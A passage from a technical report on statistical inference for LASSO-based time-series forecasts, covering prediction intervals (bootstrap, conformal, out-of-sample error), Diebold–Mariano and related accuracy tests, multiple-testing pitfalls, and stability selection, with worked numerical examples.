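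The table shows the same calculation for the earlier example with five strong and 95 useless predictors, at the penalty level that gives the best LASSO forecasts (1.4 standard errors). The interval is ±1.96 s.

| Observations | Coefficients | s² | Variance of the forecast error | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 | LASSO | 1.00 | 1.05 | 94% |
| 400 | Refitted | 0.90 | 1.15 | 92% |
| 120 | LASSO | 1.00 | 1.17 | 93% |
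| 120 | Refitted | 0.60 | 1.50 | 78% |

Refitting doesn't change which variables are selected. Shrinkage stops the LASSO from fitting the noise as closely, so its residuals measure the noise level almost accurately once the forecaster corrects for the number of selected predictors. Refitting removes the bias from the coefficients but makes the forecast interval too narrow, by an amount that depends on the penalty. With a penalty of 2.6 standard errors, where the LASSO keeps about one useless predictor, the refitted model's coverage with 120 observations is 93 percent.

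### The conditional mean and the future value

An interval can be built for the conditional mean, which is the average outcome given today's predictors, or for the future outcome itself. The second interval must also be wide enough for the future noise, and this noise makes it much less sensitive to mistakes about the coefficients.

Suppose the coefficient error has a variance of 0.20 times the noise variance, but the naive formula puts it at 0.05. The nominal 95 percent interval for the mean is then half as long as it should be, and its coverage is 67 percent. The interval for the future value uses a variance of 1.05 times the noise variance instead of 1.20, and its coverage is 93 percent. As the sample grows with a fixed number of predictors, the coefficient error goes to zero while the noise stays. Leeb (2009), in *Conditional Predictive Inference Post Model Selection*, concludes that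 all sensible selection rules perform alike for prediction in large samples. That result is little help in a ten-year window with 100 candidate predictors, where the coefficient error is not small.

*Valid confidence intervals for post-model-selection predictors* (Bachoc, Leeb and Pötscher, 2014) extends the simultaneous intervals of Berk and colleagues from coefficients to forecasts. The intervals are for the mean, meaning the best forecast from the selected predictors at today's values, and Bachoc and colleagues warn against mistaking them for prediction intervals. For forecasts, the multiplier K depends on today's values of all the candidates, including the dropped ones, so a forecaster who observes only the selected predictors needs a larger K. Forecasts can also require much larger multipliers than coefficients do. With many uncorrelated candidates, K is at least about 0.64√p for the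 least favourable predictor values, where p is the number of candidates. For 100 candidates that is 6.4, whereas 3.47 is enough for the coefficients.

The "best forecast from the selected predictors" can be defined in two ways. The first uses the coefficients that would fit best at the predictor values in this particular sample. The second uses the coefficients from the population regression on the selected predictors, which give the smallest expected error for a new outcome. Bachoc, Leeb and Pötscher prove coverage of the first at every sample size, given normal errors with constant variance and an independent estimate of that variance. Their coverage result for the second requires a large sample, a fixed number of predictors, and a selection rule that almost never drops predictors with clearly non-zero coefficients. The predictors may be weakly dependent over time, but the errors must be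 independent.

They ran simulations with ten candidate predictors, a LASSO with a cross-validated λ, and three correlation patterns. They searched for the coefficient values where nominal 95 percent intervals had the worst coverage. The table gives the range of this worst coverage across the three patterns.

| Observations | Version of the target | Naive | Simultaneous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
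| 20 | Sample | 88–90% | 100% |
| 20 | Population | 18–46% | 48–86% |
| 100 | Sample | 88–90% | 99–100% |
| 100 | Population | 87–90% | 99–100% |

With 20 observations, the LASSO often dropped predictors whose coefficients were not small, which puts the sample and population versions of the target far apart. Selection by AIC had much less of this problem, and naive intervals after it covered the population version 79 to 80 percent of the time. Bachoc, Leeb and Pötscher also concede that if today's values of all the candidates are available and the full linear model is correct, its mean is a better target than the best forecast from the selected predictors. This seems right, and it limits the use of their intervals to cases where the forecaster will collect only the selected series.

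### What Leeb proved about prediction intervals

Leeb considers the future value. The data are independent and normal, and the forecaster fits each candidate model by least squares. For a model with m coefficients, including the intercept, the interval is

forecast ± 1.96 × s × √(T/(T + 1 − m)),

and the forecaster selects the model for which s²T/(T + 1 − m) is smallest. Coverage here means the share of future outcomes that fall inside the intervals from this one fitted model. That suits a forecaster who fits a model once and then uses it for months.

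The theorem needs no sparsity and holds for all coefficient values at once. Coverage is within 1/√T + ε of 95 percent, except with probability at most

7 × exp(log N − ½(T − M) × ε²/(ε + 2)),

where N is the number of candidate models and M the number of coefficients in the largest. The theorem allows ε up to 0.69. What matters is whether T − M is large compared with log N.

With 100 candidate predictors and at most five in the model, N is about 79 million. With 120 observations, the bound on the probability is above one for every permitted ε, so the theorem guarantees nothing. About 46,000 observations are needed to guarantee, with probability 0.95, that coverage is within five percentage points of 95%. Leeb describes the bounds as conservative, and his simulations support this. The simulations used 2,000 observations and 1,000 predictors in 50 blocks, with a search that removed one block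 at a time.

| Design | Variance of the forecast error, one run | Median coverage, 100 runs | Lowest coverage, 100 runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse | 1.12 | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Not sparse | 1.93 | 94.2% | 92.4% |

The noise variance was one. In the design without sparsity, the search kept 900 predictors, the forecasts were poor, and the interval was correctly wide. Neither the theorem nor this simulation supports the claim in Dustin and Clarke's (2023) *Post-model-selection prediction for GLM's* that Leeb's result is confined to high sparsity. The theorem's restrictive conditions are independence, normality and enough observations for the size of the search.

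Leeb's methods do not work with shrunken coefficients. But a stronger form of the theorem covers all candidate models simultaneously, so it applies to a LASSO followed by a refit. In the example with 120 observations and five strong predictors, his correction raises the coverage of the refitted model's intervals only from 78 to 83 percent, because the LASSO in effect searched far more models than 120 observations can support.

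### Rerunning the selection in a bootstrap

With time series, a bootstrap that repeats the selection in every artificial sample works as follows:

1. Cut the sample into blocks of, say, 12 consecutive months, keeping each outcome together with its predictors and their lags. Draw blocks with replacement until the artificial sample has T months.
2. Choose λ again, run the LASSO again, and compute the forecast at today's actual predictor values.
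3. Add a residual drawn at random from the original LASSO fit, scaled up for the number of selected predictors.
4. Repeat this many times and report the 2.5 and 97.5 percent quantiles.

Each block preserves the serial correlation within it, but the joins between blocks break it. The method treats every block as equally likely to recur, so it assumes that the series are stationary (their joint distribution does not change over time). It also assumes that dependence fades within the length of a block. Ten years of data contain only ten separate one-year blocks, so the artificial samples differ from each other in a fairly crude way. If copies of the same month end up in both the training and the validation data, cross-validation will choose too small a λ, so the forecaster should keep all copies of a block in the same fold.

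Schemet, Groll and Friedrich-Welz (2026), in *Selection instability and coefficient uncertainty in Cox modelling after Lasso selection*, tested whether a bootstrap needs to repeat the selection. In simulated survival data, intervals from a bootstrap that kept the selected set fixed often covered the true coefficients much too rarely. Repeating the selection generally brought coverage closer to the nominal level, though unevenly across settings. They know of no formal theory for the procedure. Their intervals are for coefficients, which are the hardest case for the bootstrap, and their simulated patients are independent.

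Dustin and Clarke simulated prediction intervals after using AIC to select from 25 predictors, four of which were relevant. The data were independent and the nominal level was 95 percent.

| Observations | Interval | Coverage | Average width |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | Standard | 88% | 3.6 |
| 50 | Bootstrap | 99% | 8.8 |
| 50 | Calibrated | 98% | 5.5 |
| 100 | Standard | 91% | 3.6 |
| 100 | Bootstrap | 92% | 3.8 |
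| 100 | Calibrated | 93% | 4.1 |
| 200 | Standard | 92% | 3.7 |
| 200 | Bootstrap | 91% | 3.6 |
| 200 | Calibrated | 93% | 4.0 |

Someone who knew the true coefficients would report an interval 3.65 wide. With 50 observations, the standard interval is no wider than that, even though it uses estimated coefficients. The bootstrap interval is far too wide, probably because 50 draws with replacement contain only about 32 different observations, and selecting from 25 predictors works much worse with 32 observations than with 50.

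For the calibrated interval, Dustin and Clarke replaced 1.96 by the multiplier that gave 95 percent coverage on held-out data. This multiplier was 2.95 with 50 observations, 2.20 with 100 and 2.10 with 200. They held out observations at random, but with time series the forecaster should hold out later months.

### Taking the variance from out-of-sample errors

The simplest remedy is to base the interval on past forecast errors instead of residuals. A forecaster who has made 120 forecasts from rolling windows has 120 such errors, and each includes future noise, error from using the wrong model and error in the estimated coefficients. The interval is the new forecast plus or minus 1.96 times the root mean squared error of those forecasts. This works for both LASSO and refitted coefficients, provided that the forecaster reran the whole selection in every window.

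The estimated root mean squared error is precise enough for most purposes. With 120 independent normal errors, its relative standard error is about 6.5 percent, and an estimate that is one standard error too low reduces the coverage of a 95 percent interval to 93 percent. With 24 errors, the relative standard error is about 14 percent, and coverage in the same case is 91 percent. Serial correlation in the squared errors increases both standard errors and lowers coverage further.

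If the forecaster tries ten specifications and keeps the one with the smallest out-of-sample error, that error will tend to be too low, just as s² was, because it is the smallest of ten. The forecaster can avoid this by keeping a last stretch of data out of the comparison and measuring the chosen model's error on it. The method also assumes that the errors are roughly normal with a stable variance. It gives no interval for the conditional mean, because the forecaster cannot tell how much of each past error was noise.

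### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction drops the normality assumption. In the split version, the forecaster trains the model on the early part of the sample and computes the absolute forecast errors on the later part (the calibration errors). With n calibration errors and a 95 percent target, the half-width of the interval is the error with rank 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up, counting from the smallest. For n = 120 this is the 115th smallest error. With fewer than 19 calibration errors the interval is infinite.

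If the observations are exchangeable, which means that reordering them does not change their joint distribution, coverage is at least 95 percent. This holds however the forecaster chose the predictors and even if the model is bad, though a bad model makes the interval wide.

Time series are not exchangeable. Sabashvili (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting*, warns that naive use on such data loses the coverage guarantee. Even so, split conformal intervals often work well on time series, and Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, explain why. For a model trained on separate data and a stationary series, they prove that the loss of coverage is at most

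τ/(n + 1) + 2β(τ)

for whichever gap τ makes this smallest. Here β(τ) measures how far stretches of the series that are τ periods apart are from being independent. (Models that use lagged data need a slightly larger bound.) Suppose the forecast errors are correlated for up to 11 months and independent beyond that. Then β(11) is zero, and with 120 calibration errors the loss is at most 11/121, or 9 percentage points. With 1,000 errors it is about 1 point. No bound of this form can be much better, because they also construct stationary series whose loss is a fixed fraction of it.

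The result extends to a model trained on the earlier part of the same series, with extra terms because the first calibration months are close to the training data. If the series is persistent, however, the formal guarantee for a LASSO trained this way may be vacuous. A dividend yield that drifts for years, for example, keeps β(τ) large at every practical gap. For a model trained on separate data, what matters is the dependence in its forecast errors, which is usually weaker than the dependence in the predictors.

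Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, ask how a forecaster should react when intervals with a nominal level of 90 percent contain only 85 percent of the outcomes. If misses are independent, with n calibration errors and m later forecasts, the realised coverage has a standard error of

√(0.9 × 0.1 × (1/n + 1/m)).

With 120 calibration errors and 120 test errors, the standard deviation of realised coverage is 3.9 percentage points, so a shortfall of five points is unremarkable. With 1,000 of each it is 1.3 points, and the same shortfall is strong evidence of a fault. These figures use a variance of 0.09 for each miss, which must be replaced by a long-run variance when misses cluster, as they often do. Zhai and colleagues estimate the long-run variance by dividing the calibration period into blocks and comparing the share of errors below the cutoff across blocks.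 They assume stationarity and a model trained on independent data. If the errors have very long memory, realised coverage is not approximately normal, and they provide a different block method for that case.

Splitting the sample leaves fewer months for estimation, which is a problem when there are only 120. Chernozhukov, Wüthrich and Zhu (2017), in *An Exact and Robust Conformal Inference Method for Counterfactual and Synthetic Controls*, use the whole sample. They designed the method to estimate what would have happened without a policy, but the steps for a forecast are the same. The forecaster guesses a value for next month, adds it to the data, runs the estimation on all T + 1 months, and checks whether the last residual is unusually large compared with the others. The comparison moves residuals in blocks to preserve serial correlation. The interval contains every guess whose residual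 is not unusually large.

The method avoids the problem of understated variance by including next month's guessed value in the fit, which makes its residual too small for the same reason as all the others. In a simulation with 19 periods before the policy, 50 comparison series and autocorrelated errors, the tests rejected at about the right rate. They were substantially distorted when the estimation left out the last period, as an ordinary forecast does. The simulation used a weighted average of the comparison series rather than a LASSO, but the theory also covers a LASSO with a fixed limit on the sum of absolute coefficients.

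Chernozhukov, Wüthrich and Zhu give two alternative sets of conditions. The data may have trends if the estimator is consistent and the errors are stationary and weakly dependent. If the model is wrong, the data must be stationary and weakly dependent, and changing a few observations must barely affect the fitted values. The LASSO can meet the requirement on fitted values even when its selected set is unstable, since swapping one near-duplicate predictor for another hardly changes the forecast.

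### When the errors themselves change

All these remedies use past errors or past data to describe the next error. If the standard deviation of the forecast errors doubles after a financial crisis, a 95 percent interval calibrated on the years before covers about 67 percent of outcomes, whether its half-width came from a bootstrap, a root mean squared error or a conformal rank. A rolling set of recent errors adapts faster but is smaller, and 24 errors are barely enough for a 95 percent conformal interval, whose half-width is then the largest of them.

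*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues, 2025) groups the responses into weighting calibration errors unequally, updating the distribution of the errors, and adjusting the target level as outcomes arrive. With the last approach, the forecaster raises the target after every miss and lowers it after every hit. With a 95 percent goal and a step of 0.01, one miss moves the target from 95 to 95.95 percent, and 19 hits in a row bring it back. Over a long period, about 95 percent of the intervals will contain the outcome even if the series is not stationary. This guarantee is an average over time, so the intervals could still be too narrow in the first months of every crisis and too wide for years afterwards.

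## Testing forecast accuracy when the LASSO chose the model

Many forecasters never interpret the coefficients and want to know only whether the LASSO forecasts better than a simple benchmark, such as an autoregression, which predicts a series from its own past. Changes in the selected variables do not complicate this question, because the forecast errors still come from the same procedure, and the forecaster can compare them with the benchmark's errors over the same months.

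However, accuracy is a poor guide to which predictors matter. In *Forecasting in the Fog*, Agyekum and Obese (2026) forecast US inflation with several models, each trained once on the data available at the time and once on later, revised data. Accuracy hardly differed between the two. But when the predictors in a random forest (an average of many decision trees) were ranked by how much they moved the forecasts, one inflation index came first of nine with revised data and sixth with real-time data.

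### The Diebold–Mariano statistic

Diebold and Mariano proposed the standard test in 1995. For each month in the test period, the forecaster computes the difference between the two losses,

d(t) = (benchmark error)² − (LASSO error)².

If the autoregression misses by 1.2 and the LASSO by 0.9, the difference is 1.44 − 0.81 = 0.63. With P forecasts, the statistic is

DM = (average of d) / √(Ω/P),

where Ω is the long-run variance of d. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) describe it as essentially a robust t-statistic, and it works for many loss functions besides squared error.

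Suppose that over 120 months the difference d averages 0.10 in the LASSO's favour, with a standard deviation of 0.60. Without serial correlation, DM is 0.10/(0.60/√120) = 1.83, and the two-sided p-value is 0.07. If neighbouring differences have a correlation of 0.2, Ω is 1.4 times the ordinary variance, DM falls to 1.54, and the p-value rises to 0.12.

With the same standard deviation and no serial correlation, the test needs about 280 forecasts to detect a true difference of 0.10 with 80 percent probability. To detect a difference of 0.05, it needs about 1,130, or 94 years of monthly forecasts.

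For forecasts several months ahead, the usual estimate of Ω can also be negative, because it gives full weight to the few autocovariances it includes. For three-month-ahead forecasts, if the estimated variance is 1 and the first two autocovariances are −0.4 and −0.2, the estimate is 1 − 0.8 − 0.4 = −0.2, and the test statistic cannot be computed. *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* (Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse, 2017) shows that this happens frequently in samples of realistic size. The Newey–West weights, which are 2/3 and 1/3 here, avoid the problem and give an estimate of 0.33.

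A result from one series may not hold for another. *A Comparison of High-Dimensional Variable Selection Procedures for Electricity Spot Price Forecasting* (2026) compares the LASSO with the elastic net, which adds a penalty on squared coefficients to the LASSO's penalty, in six European price areas. The elastic net was significantly more accurate at 23 of the 24 hours of the day in Germany–Luxembourg, 21 in Spain and all 24 in France, and the LASSO was significantly more accurate at none in these areas. In the Swedish area SE3, the LASSO was significantly more accurate.

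### Two meanings of equal accuracy

The null hypothesis of equal accuracy can refer to the models at their true coefficients or to the forecasting methods as people run them. West (1996) developed the theory for the first. *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (Giacomini and White, 2006) developed it for the second, keeping the effect of estimation error in the hypothesis and allowing the models to be wrong.

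The two hypotheses can favour different models. Suppose ten predictors together explain 0.06 of the variance of an outcome, and the remaining noise has variance one. The benchmark ignores them and forecasts the known mean. The rival estimates their ten coefficients by least squares in a rolling window. The formula for estimation risk from the beginning of the report gives these expected losses:

| Estimation window | Benchmark | Ten predictors |
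| --- | --- | --- |
| 120 months | 1.06 | 1.09 |
| 360 months | 1.06 | 1.03 |
| True coefficients known | 1.06 | 1.00 |

Under West's reading, the ten-predictor model is more accurate. Under Giacomini and White's reading, the benchmark is more accurate with ten years of data and less accurate with thirty. A forecaster who has to publish a number next month needs Giacomini and White's reading, while an economist asking whether the ten series contain any information about the outcome needs West's.

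Diebold argues in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* that he and Mariano meant their test for comparing forecasts, and that much of the later literature misuses it to compare models. For models, he recommends full-sample comparisons as simpler and more compelling. With a LASSO, though, a full-sample comparison runs into the difficulties of inference after selection, so his advice is harder to follow than it is with two models fixed in advance.

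### Nested models

One model nests another if it contains all of the other's predictors. A LASSO whose candidates include the lags in the benchmark autoregression typically nests that autoregression. If none of the extra candidates matters, the two models are identical at their true coefficients, so d(t) is zero in every month and so is its variance. Any difference between them in the data then comes from estimation error, so the normal approximation for DM fails.

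With least squares, estimating useless coefficients biases the DM test against the larger model. Suppose a forecaster estimates the coefficients of ten useless predictors on 120 months and then forecasts the next 120. This adds 0.092 to the expected loss, and DM centres on about −1.6 instead of zero. A one-sided 5 percent test then favours the larger model in only about 0.1 percent of samples. Clark, who surveyed these tests with McCracken, writes in the forum thread *DMARIANO* that the ordinary test is conservative at short horizons, so a rejection in favour of the larger model is a good sign that it forecasts better in samples of that size. Clark and McCracken found a bootstrap more accurate.

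The DM statistic may be undefined when the LASSO chose the model. In the earlier example with 120 months and 100 candidates, the theory-based λ was about four standard errors. If the 100 candidates are all useless and uncorrelated with each other, the LASSO drops all of them in more than 99 percent of samples. Its forecasts then equal the benchmark's, so the numerator and denominator of DM are both zero.

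### Fixed and rolling estimation

Under a fixed scheme, the forecaster estimates the coefficients once, on the first R observations, and uses them for all P later forecasts instead of re-estimating them in each rolling window.

This choice matters for the Giacomini–White hypothesis. Suppose an outcome has mean 0.1 and variance one. The benchmark method always forecasts zero, so its expected loss is 1 + 0.1² = 1.01. The rival method uses the average of 100 past observations as its forecast. Its expected loss is also 1 + 1/100 = 1.01, so the two methods are equally accurate.

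Under the fixed scheme, the rival uses the same average in every later month. If that average happens to be 0.15, its forecasts have an expected loss of 1.0025, which is 0.0075 better than the benchmark. DM then centres on 0.025 × √P, which is a harmless 0.25 with 100 forecasts but 2.5 with 10,000, and keeps growing although the null hypothesis is true. *Diverging Tests of Equal Predictive Ability* (McCracken, 2020) gives a counterexample of this kind to the claim that the statistic is normal in large samples, in which it diverges with probability one under the null. The problem is small in practice when the test period is no longer than the estimation period. In *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, McCracken (2019) found in simulations that the Giacomini–White tests can be accurate and powerful in large enough samples.

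In a rolling scheme, the estimation error changes as the window moves, so it eventually averages out. But neighbouring windows overlap almost entirely, so much the same error stays in the forecasts for years. A long-run variance estimate that uses only a few autocovariances misses most of this persistence. *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* reports that the Giacomini–White approach can seriously distort tests of equal average accuracy, and proposes an alternative procedure.

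The same article rejects the conditional version of the hypothesis, that current information cannot predict which method will do better next month. In the example, the expected difference given the current average is 0.1² − (average − 0.1)², which is zero only if the average is exactly 0 or 0.2. A rolling average will almost never equal either number, so we can tell that the conditional hypothesis is false without looking at the data.

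### How estimation risk enters the test loss

Escanciano and Parra (2024), in *Extending the Scope of Inference About Predictive Ability to Machine Learning Methods*, ask when West's approach works with a LASSO. They use a fixed scheme and split the average loss in the test period into two parts:

average test loss = average loss at the true coefficients + estimation risk.

The "true coefficients" are those of the best linear projection on all the candidate predictors. The first part is an ordinary average, so it is approximately normal, and its standard error comes from the long-run variance. The usual interval, average loss plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is valid for the expected loss at the true coefficients if estimation risk is small compared with the standard error.

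Under squared-error loss, with independent normal errors, the expected estimation risk is the average squared gap between the LASSO forecast and the best linear forecast. It is never negative, so it can only shift the interval upwards. With 120 test months, a noise variance of one and an average squared gap of 0.10, the centre of a 95 percent interval is about 0.7 standard errors too high, and coverage is about 89 percent.

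Escanciano and Parra prove that estimation risk becomes negligible under two main conditions.

The score is the derivative of the loss with respect to the coefficients. If its mean at the true coefficients is zero, the expected loss is flat there, so a small error in the coefficients changes the expected loss only roughly in proportion to the square of that error. With squared-error loss, the score for predictor j is −2xⱼu, where u is the error of the best linear projection. Its mean is zero because u is uncorrelated with every predictor.

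Absolute-error loss can break this condition because the LASSO estimates a conditional mean, while the conditional median minimises expected absolute error. The score is now −xⱼ times the sign of the error, and its mean is zero if positive and negative errors are equally likely at all values of the predictors. If the probability of a negative error instead rises by five percentage points whenever a predictor rises by one standard deviation, the mean of the score is 0.10, and shrinking this predictor's coefficient by λ changes the expected absolute error by about 0.10 × λ.

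With 100 candidates, equal estimation and test samples, errors close to normal and the theory-based λ, the effect of shrinking one strong coefficient is as follows:

| Observations in each sample | λ | Squared error: shift in standard errors | Absolute error: shift in standard errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 120 | 0.37 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.043 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The absolute-error column shows only the part that comes from the non-zero score. More data removes the problem for squared error but not for absolute error. Escanciano and Parra originally rejected absolute-error loss more or less outright. In their May 2025 revision, they accept it when the errors are symmetric around zero given the predictors, and warn that it can fail otherwise. The score is also zero when the forecaster estimates the model with the same loss function used to evaluate the forecasts, so one solution is a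 LASSO that minimises absolute errors.

The average squared gap must shrink faster than 1/√P, the rate at which the standard error shrinks as the test sample size P grows. Without further assumptions, the LASSO's average shrinks only in proportion to √(log p/R), where p is the number of candidate predictors and R is the estimation sample size. If the test sample grows along with the estimation sample, this average never becomes small compared with the standard error. Escanciano and Parra give a lower bound that applies to every estimator, so replacing the LASSO with a neural network would not help in the worst case.

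The fast rate is available if

s log p / (κ√R)

is close to zero, where s is the number of predictors that matter and κ is the smallest eigenvalue of the predictors' covariance matrix. Near-duplicate predictors make κ small. Apart from κ, this is the ratio that the debiased LASSO needed, with the estimation sample R in place of T, and it is just as far from zero in ordinary forecasting samples. So a forecaster who turned from coefficients to forecasts in order to avoid assuming sparsity has to assume it after all, at least under West's reading.

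### What the simulations found

Escanciano and Parra simulated 500 datasets for each setting, with as many candidates as observations and a noise variance of one. The nonzero coefficients alternated between 1 and −1. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95 percent intervals for the expected loss at the true coefficients. T is the total number of observations, divided between estimation and testing.

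| True predictors | Test sample relative to estimation sample | T = 1,000 | T = 2,000 | T = 6,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | Equal | 75.8% | 83.6% | 89.6% |
| 5 | A quarter | 93.6% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| 5, 18 and 50 as T grows | Equal | 75.4% | 8.6% | 0.2% |
| 5, 18 and 50 as T grows | A quarter | 93.0% | 78.4% | 37.4% |
| 15, near-duplicate candidates | Equal | 46.6% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| 15, near-duplicate candidates | A quarter | 82.4% | 64.2% | 16.8% |

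Shrinkage explains most of the undercoverage in the first four rows. Shrinking a strong coefficient by λ adds λ² to the expected loss. With 500 observations for estimation, the λ used is 0.118, so five strong predictors add 0.069. The standard error of the average loss over 500 test observations is about 0.063, so the interval is off by roughly one standard error. With 50 true predictors and T = 6,000, the same calculation gives a shift of about five standard errors.

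A smaller test sample leaves the LASSO more data, so the bias with 800 estimation observations is 0.043 instead of 0.069. The interval from 200 test observations is also wider, so a given bias reduces its coverage less. Escanciano and Parra recommend using 80 percent of the data for estimation and 20 percent for testing. In a monthly dataset of 150 observations, that leaves 30 test months, and an interval for an expected loss of one would extend about 0.5 each way, which is too wide to distinguish a good model from a mediocre one.

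The near-duplicate design is extreme. All candidates are copies of one series plus a little noise, with correlations of about 0.99, and their coefficients have alternating signs. The outcome therefore depends partly on small differences between near-duplicates. These differences account for about 14% of the outcome's variance, and the LASSO misses most of them. If all the coefficients had been positive, swapping one near-duplicate for another would have reduced forecast accuracy much less.

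Low coverage here means that the interval often misses the loss of a forecaster who knows the true coefficients. The interval can still be valid for the expected loss of the fitted LASSO. With fixed estimates and stationary, weakly dependent data, the average test loss is a sample mean centered on that expected loss, whether or not the true model is sparse. A forecaster can therefore use the interval to judge how well the current fitted model will do. The low coverage matters to someone who uses the test loss to judge how predictable the outcome is, or whether one class of model could beat another with better estimates.

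The theory assumes stationary data and a fixed estimation window. The 2025 revision extends the supporting results to a wider class of dependent series and reports the same coverage figures. It still does not cover rolling or expanding windows, which most forecasters use, but mentions them as a possible extension.

It also does not settle nested comparisons. If the LASSO's extra candidates are all useless, the loss difference at the true coefficients is always zero, so it means nothing to say that estimation risk is negligible relative to that difference. Corradi (2025), in *Testing Predictive Accuracy with Penalized Regression*, studies Diebold–Mariano tests of the LASSO, the elastic net and ridge regression against benchmarks such as an autoregression. With a finite number of predictors and squared-error loss, estimation error does not add to the variance of the statistic in large samples,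 but it can leave a bias. When the number of predictors grows with the sample, estimation error can affect both the variance and the bias. In Corradi's simulations, normal critical values can be highly misleading, and the paper proposes a block bootstrap instead. Anatolyev had earlier found a similar bias for ordinary regressions with many predictors, and showed that modified test statistics could remove most of the distortion.

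### Testing whether anything is predictable

For the simplest nested comparison, in which the benchmark forecast is zero, Escanciano and Parra offer a test that avoids the negative centring. They start from an adjustment by Clark and West, who added the squared forecast back to the loss difference:

y² − (y − forecast)² + forecast² = 2 × y × forecast.

If the outcome is unpredictable, the average of this product has mean zero, however noisy the forecast is. In the example with ten useless predictors, the adjustment adds back the 0.092 lost to estimation error. The forecaster divides the average by its standard error and rejects unpredictability if the ratio exceeds the one-sided normal critical value.

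In 500 simulated samples of 1,000 observations with no predictability, this test at the 5 percent level, using ridge forecasts, rejected in 4.4 percent of samples with equal halves and 5.0 percent with an 80/20 split. When the outcome carried over 0.3 of its previous value, the test detected the predictability in 76 percent of samples with equal halves and 60 percent with the 80/20 split. With least squares forecasts and equal halves, it did so in 35 percent. A larger test sample makes predictability easier to detect but the interval around the loss less accurate.

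Escanciano and Parra advise against the LASSO in this test, because the ratio becomes 0/0 when the LASSO sets every coefficient to zero. They also expect any predictability in such series to be spread thinly over many variables.

### Many models and one test period

All these tests assume that the forecaster compares only one method with the benchmark in the test period. But a forecaster might try four rules for λ, three window lengths, two sets of lags, and the LASSO with and without refitting, which makes 48 variants. If none is truly better than the benchmark, and their test statistics are independent and normal, the chance that at least one passes a one-sided 5 percent test is 91 percent. With ten variants it is 40 percent. LASSO variants produce similar forecasts, so the real chances are lower, but they can't be calculated from a single p-value.

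Agyekum and Obese compared models and datasets in 36 cases. The only difference near significance was the advantage of a tree-based method over the Phillips curve (a regression of inflation on unemployment) at six months, with a statistic of −1.671 and a p-value of 0.097. Thirty-six tests of true null hypotheses would produce three or four p-values below 0.10 on average, so this result is weak evidence that the tree-based method is more accurate.

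A forecaster can also get a favorable result, even unintentionally, through the choice of how to divide the data between estimation and testing. When Escanciano and Parra applied their test with ridge forecasts to the daily exchange rate between the Hong Kong and US dollars, the p-value was 0.041 with a 50/50 split and 0.445 with an 80/20 split.

The forecaster can test the chosen variant on a final stretch of data held back for that purpose, as for forecast intervals, but this shortens the test period. An alternative is a test of superior predictive ability, which the survey by Masini and colleagues covers. It uses the largest statistic among all the variants and finds the cutoff with a block bootstrap, as for the joint intervals around debiased coefficients. The 5 percent cutoff rises from 1.64 for one variant to 2.57 for ten independent variants, and it rises less if the variants are similar.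 The test works only if it includes every variant the forecaster tried, and most people do not keep a record of those they abandoned early.

Neither remedy deals with the problem that many studies reuse the same decades of US inflation data. A researcher who reads that the LASSO did well after 1990 and then tests a LASSO on the same years has already used the test data in choosing the method. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, regards out-of-sample evaluation as a useful guard against overfitting but acknowledges that data mining can affect it too. Diebold is more sceptical and calls the belief that it protects well against overfitting largely false. Diebold's view seems closer to the truth when researchers try many variants, because picking the one with the best test-period results is still a way of fitting the test data.

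### Accuracy that changes over time

The Diebold–Mariano test compares two forecasts' average losses over the test period. Suppose the LASSO's loss is 0.30 lower than the benchmark's in 30 crisis months and 0.10 higher in the other 90. The average difference is zero, so the test would usually not reject equal accuracy, although the LASSO was much better in the months when forecasts probably mattered most.

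Rossi's survey shows that such changes are common. In work that Rossi cites, Goyal and Welch found that most models of stock returns that did well in the past, especially during the oil shocks of the early 1970s, later forecast worse than the historical mean. Ng and Wright found that the predictors that would have helped in the recession of 2007–09 differed from those that helped in normal times. The Federal Reserve and professional forecasters predicted too little inflation in the 1970s and too much for about two decades afterwards.

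Rossi advises testing the forecasts for instability instead of testing the coefficients for breaks, because breaks in the coefficients are neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in accuracy. A predictor with a constant coefficient of 0.5 lowers the expected loss by 0.25 when its variance is one, but by only 0.01 if its variance falls to 0.04. Conversely, if the true coefficient moves from one predictor to a near-duplicate, the forecasts hardly change. A change in the variables that LASSO selects therefore does not necessarily mean that accuracy has changed.

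A simple way to follow Rossi's advice is to compute DM over a moving window of, say, 36 of the 120 test months and plot it. This gives 85 overlapping statistics, so the most extreme one needs a larger cutoff. In the fluctuation test that Giacomini and Rossi proposed in 2010, the cutoff for windows of this relative length is about 3 instead of 1.96. Each statistic uses only 36 forecasts, so the test detects only large and sustained differences. With the standard deviation of 0.60 from the first example and no serial correlation, the average difference over 36 months would have to reach 0.30 before the plot crossed the cutoff.

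## Counting how often a variable is selected

Accuracy tests evaluate a forecasting procedure as a whole, so they do not show which predictors to trust. A popular way to identify them is to rerun the LASSO on many slightly different datasets and count how often it selects each predictor. The LASSO should keep selecting a predictor that matters when the data change slightly, and should often drop a useless one that it first selected by chance.

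The subsample selection frequency is the share of random subsamples of one dataset in which the LASSO selects a predictor. The window selection frequency is the share of rolling windows in which it does. Random subsamples all cover the same period and differ only through sampling noise, whereas rolling windows cover different periods and so also reflect any change in the economy. The theorems apply to the subsample frequency, but forecasters mostly report the window frequency.

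### Stability selection

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, turned the subsample frequency into a selection rule. With 100 candidate predictors, it works as follows:

1. Draw half of the observations at random, without replacement.
2. Run the LASSO on that half, starting with a large λ and lowering it until ten predictors have entered.
3. Repeat this for about 100 random halves and compute each predictor's selection frequency.
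4. Keep the predictors whose frequency is at least some threshold, say 0.9.

Let q be the average number of predictors that the LASSO selects in a half, p the number of candidates and π the threshold. The expected number of useless predictors that stability selection keeps is then at most

q² / ((2π − 1) × p).

With q = 10, p = 100 and π = 0.9, the bound is 100/(0.8 × 100) = 1.25.

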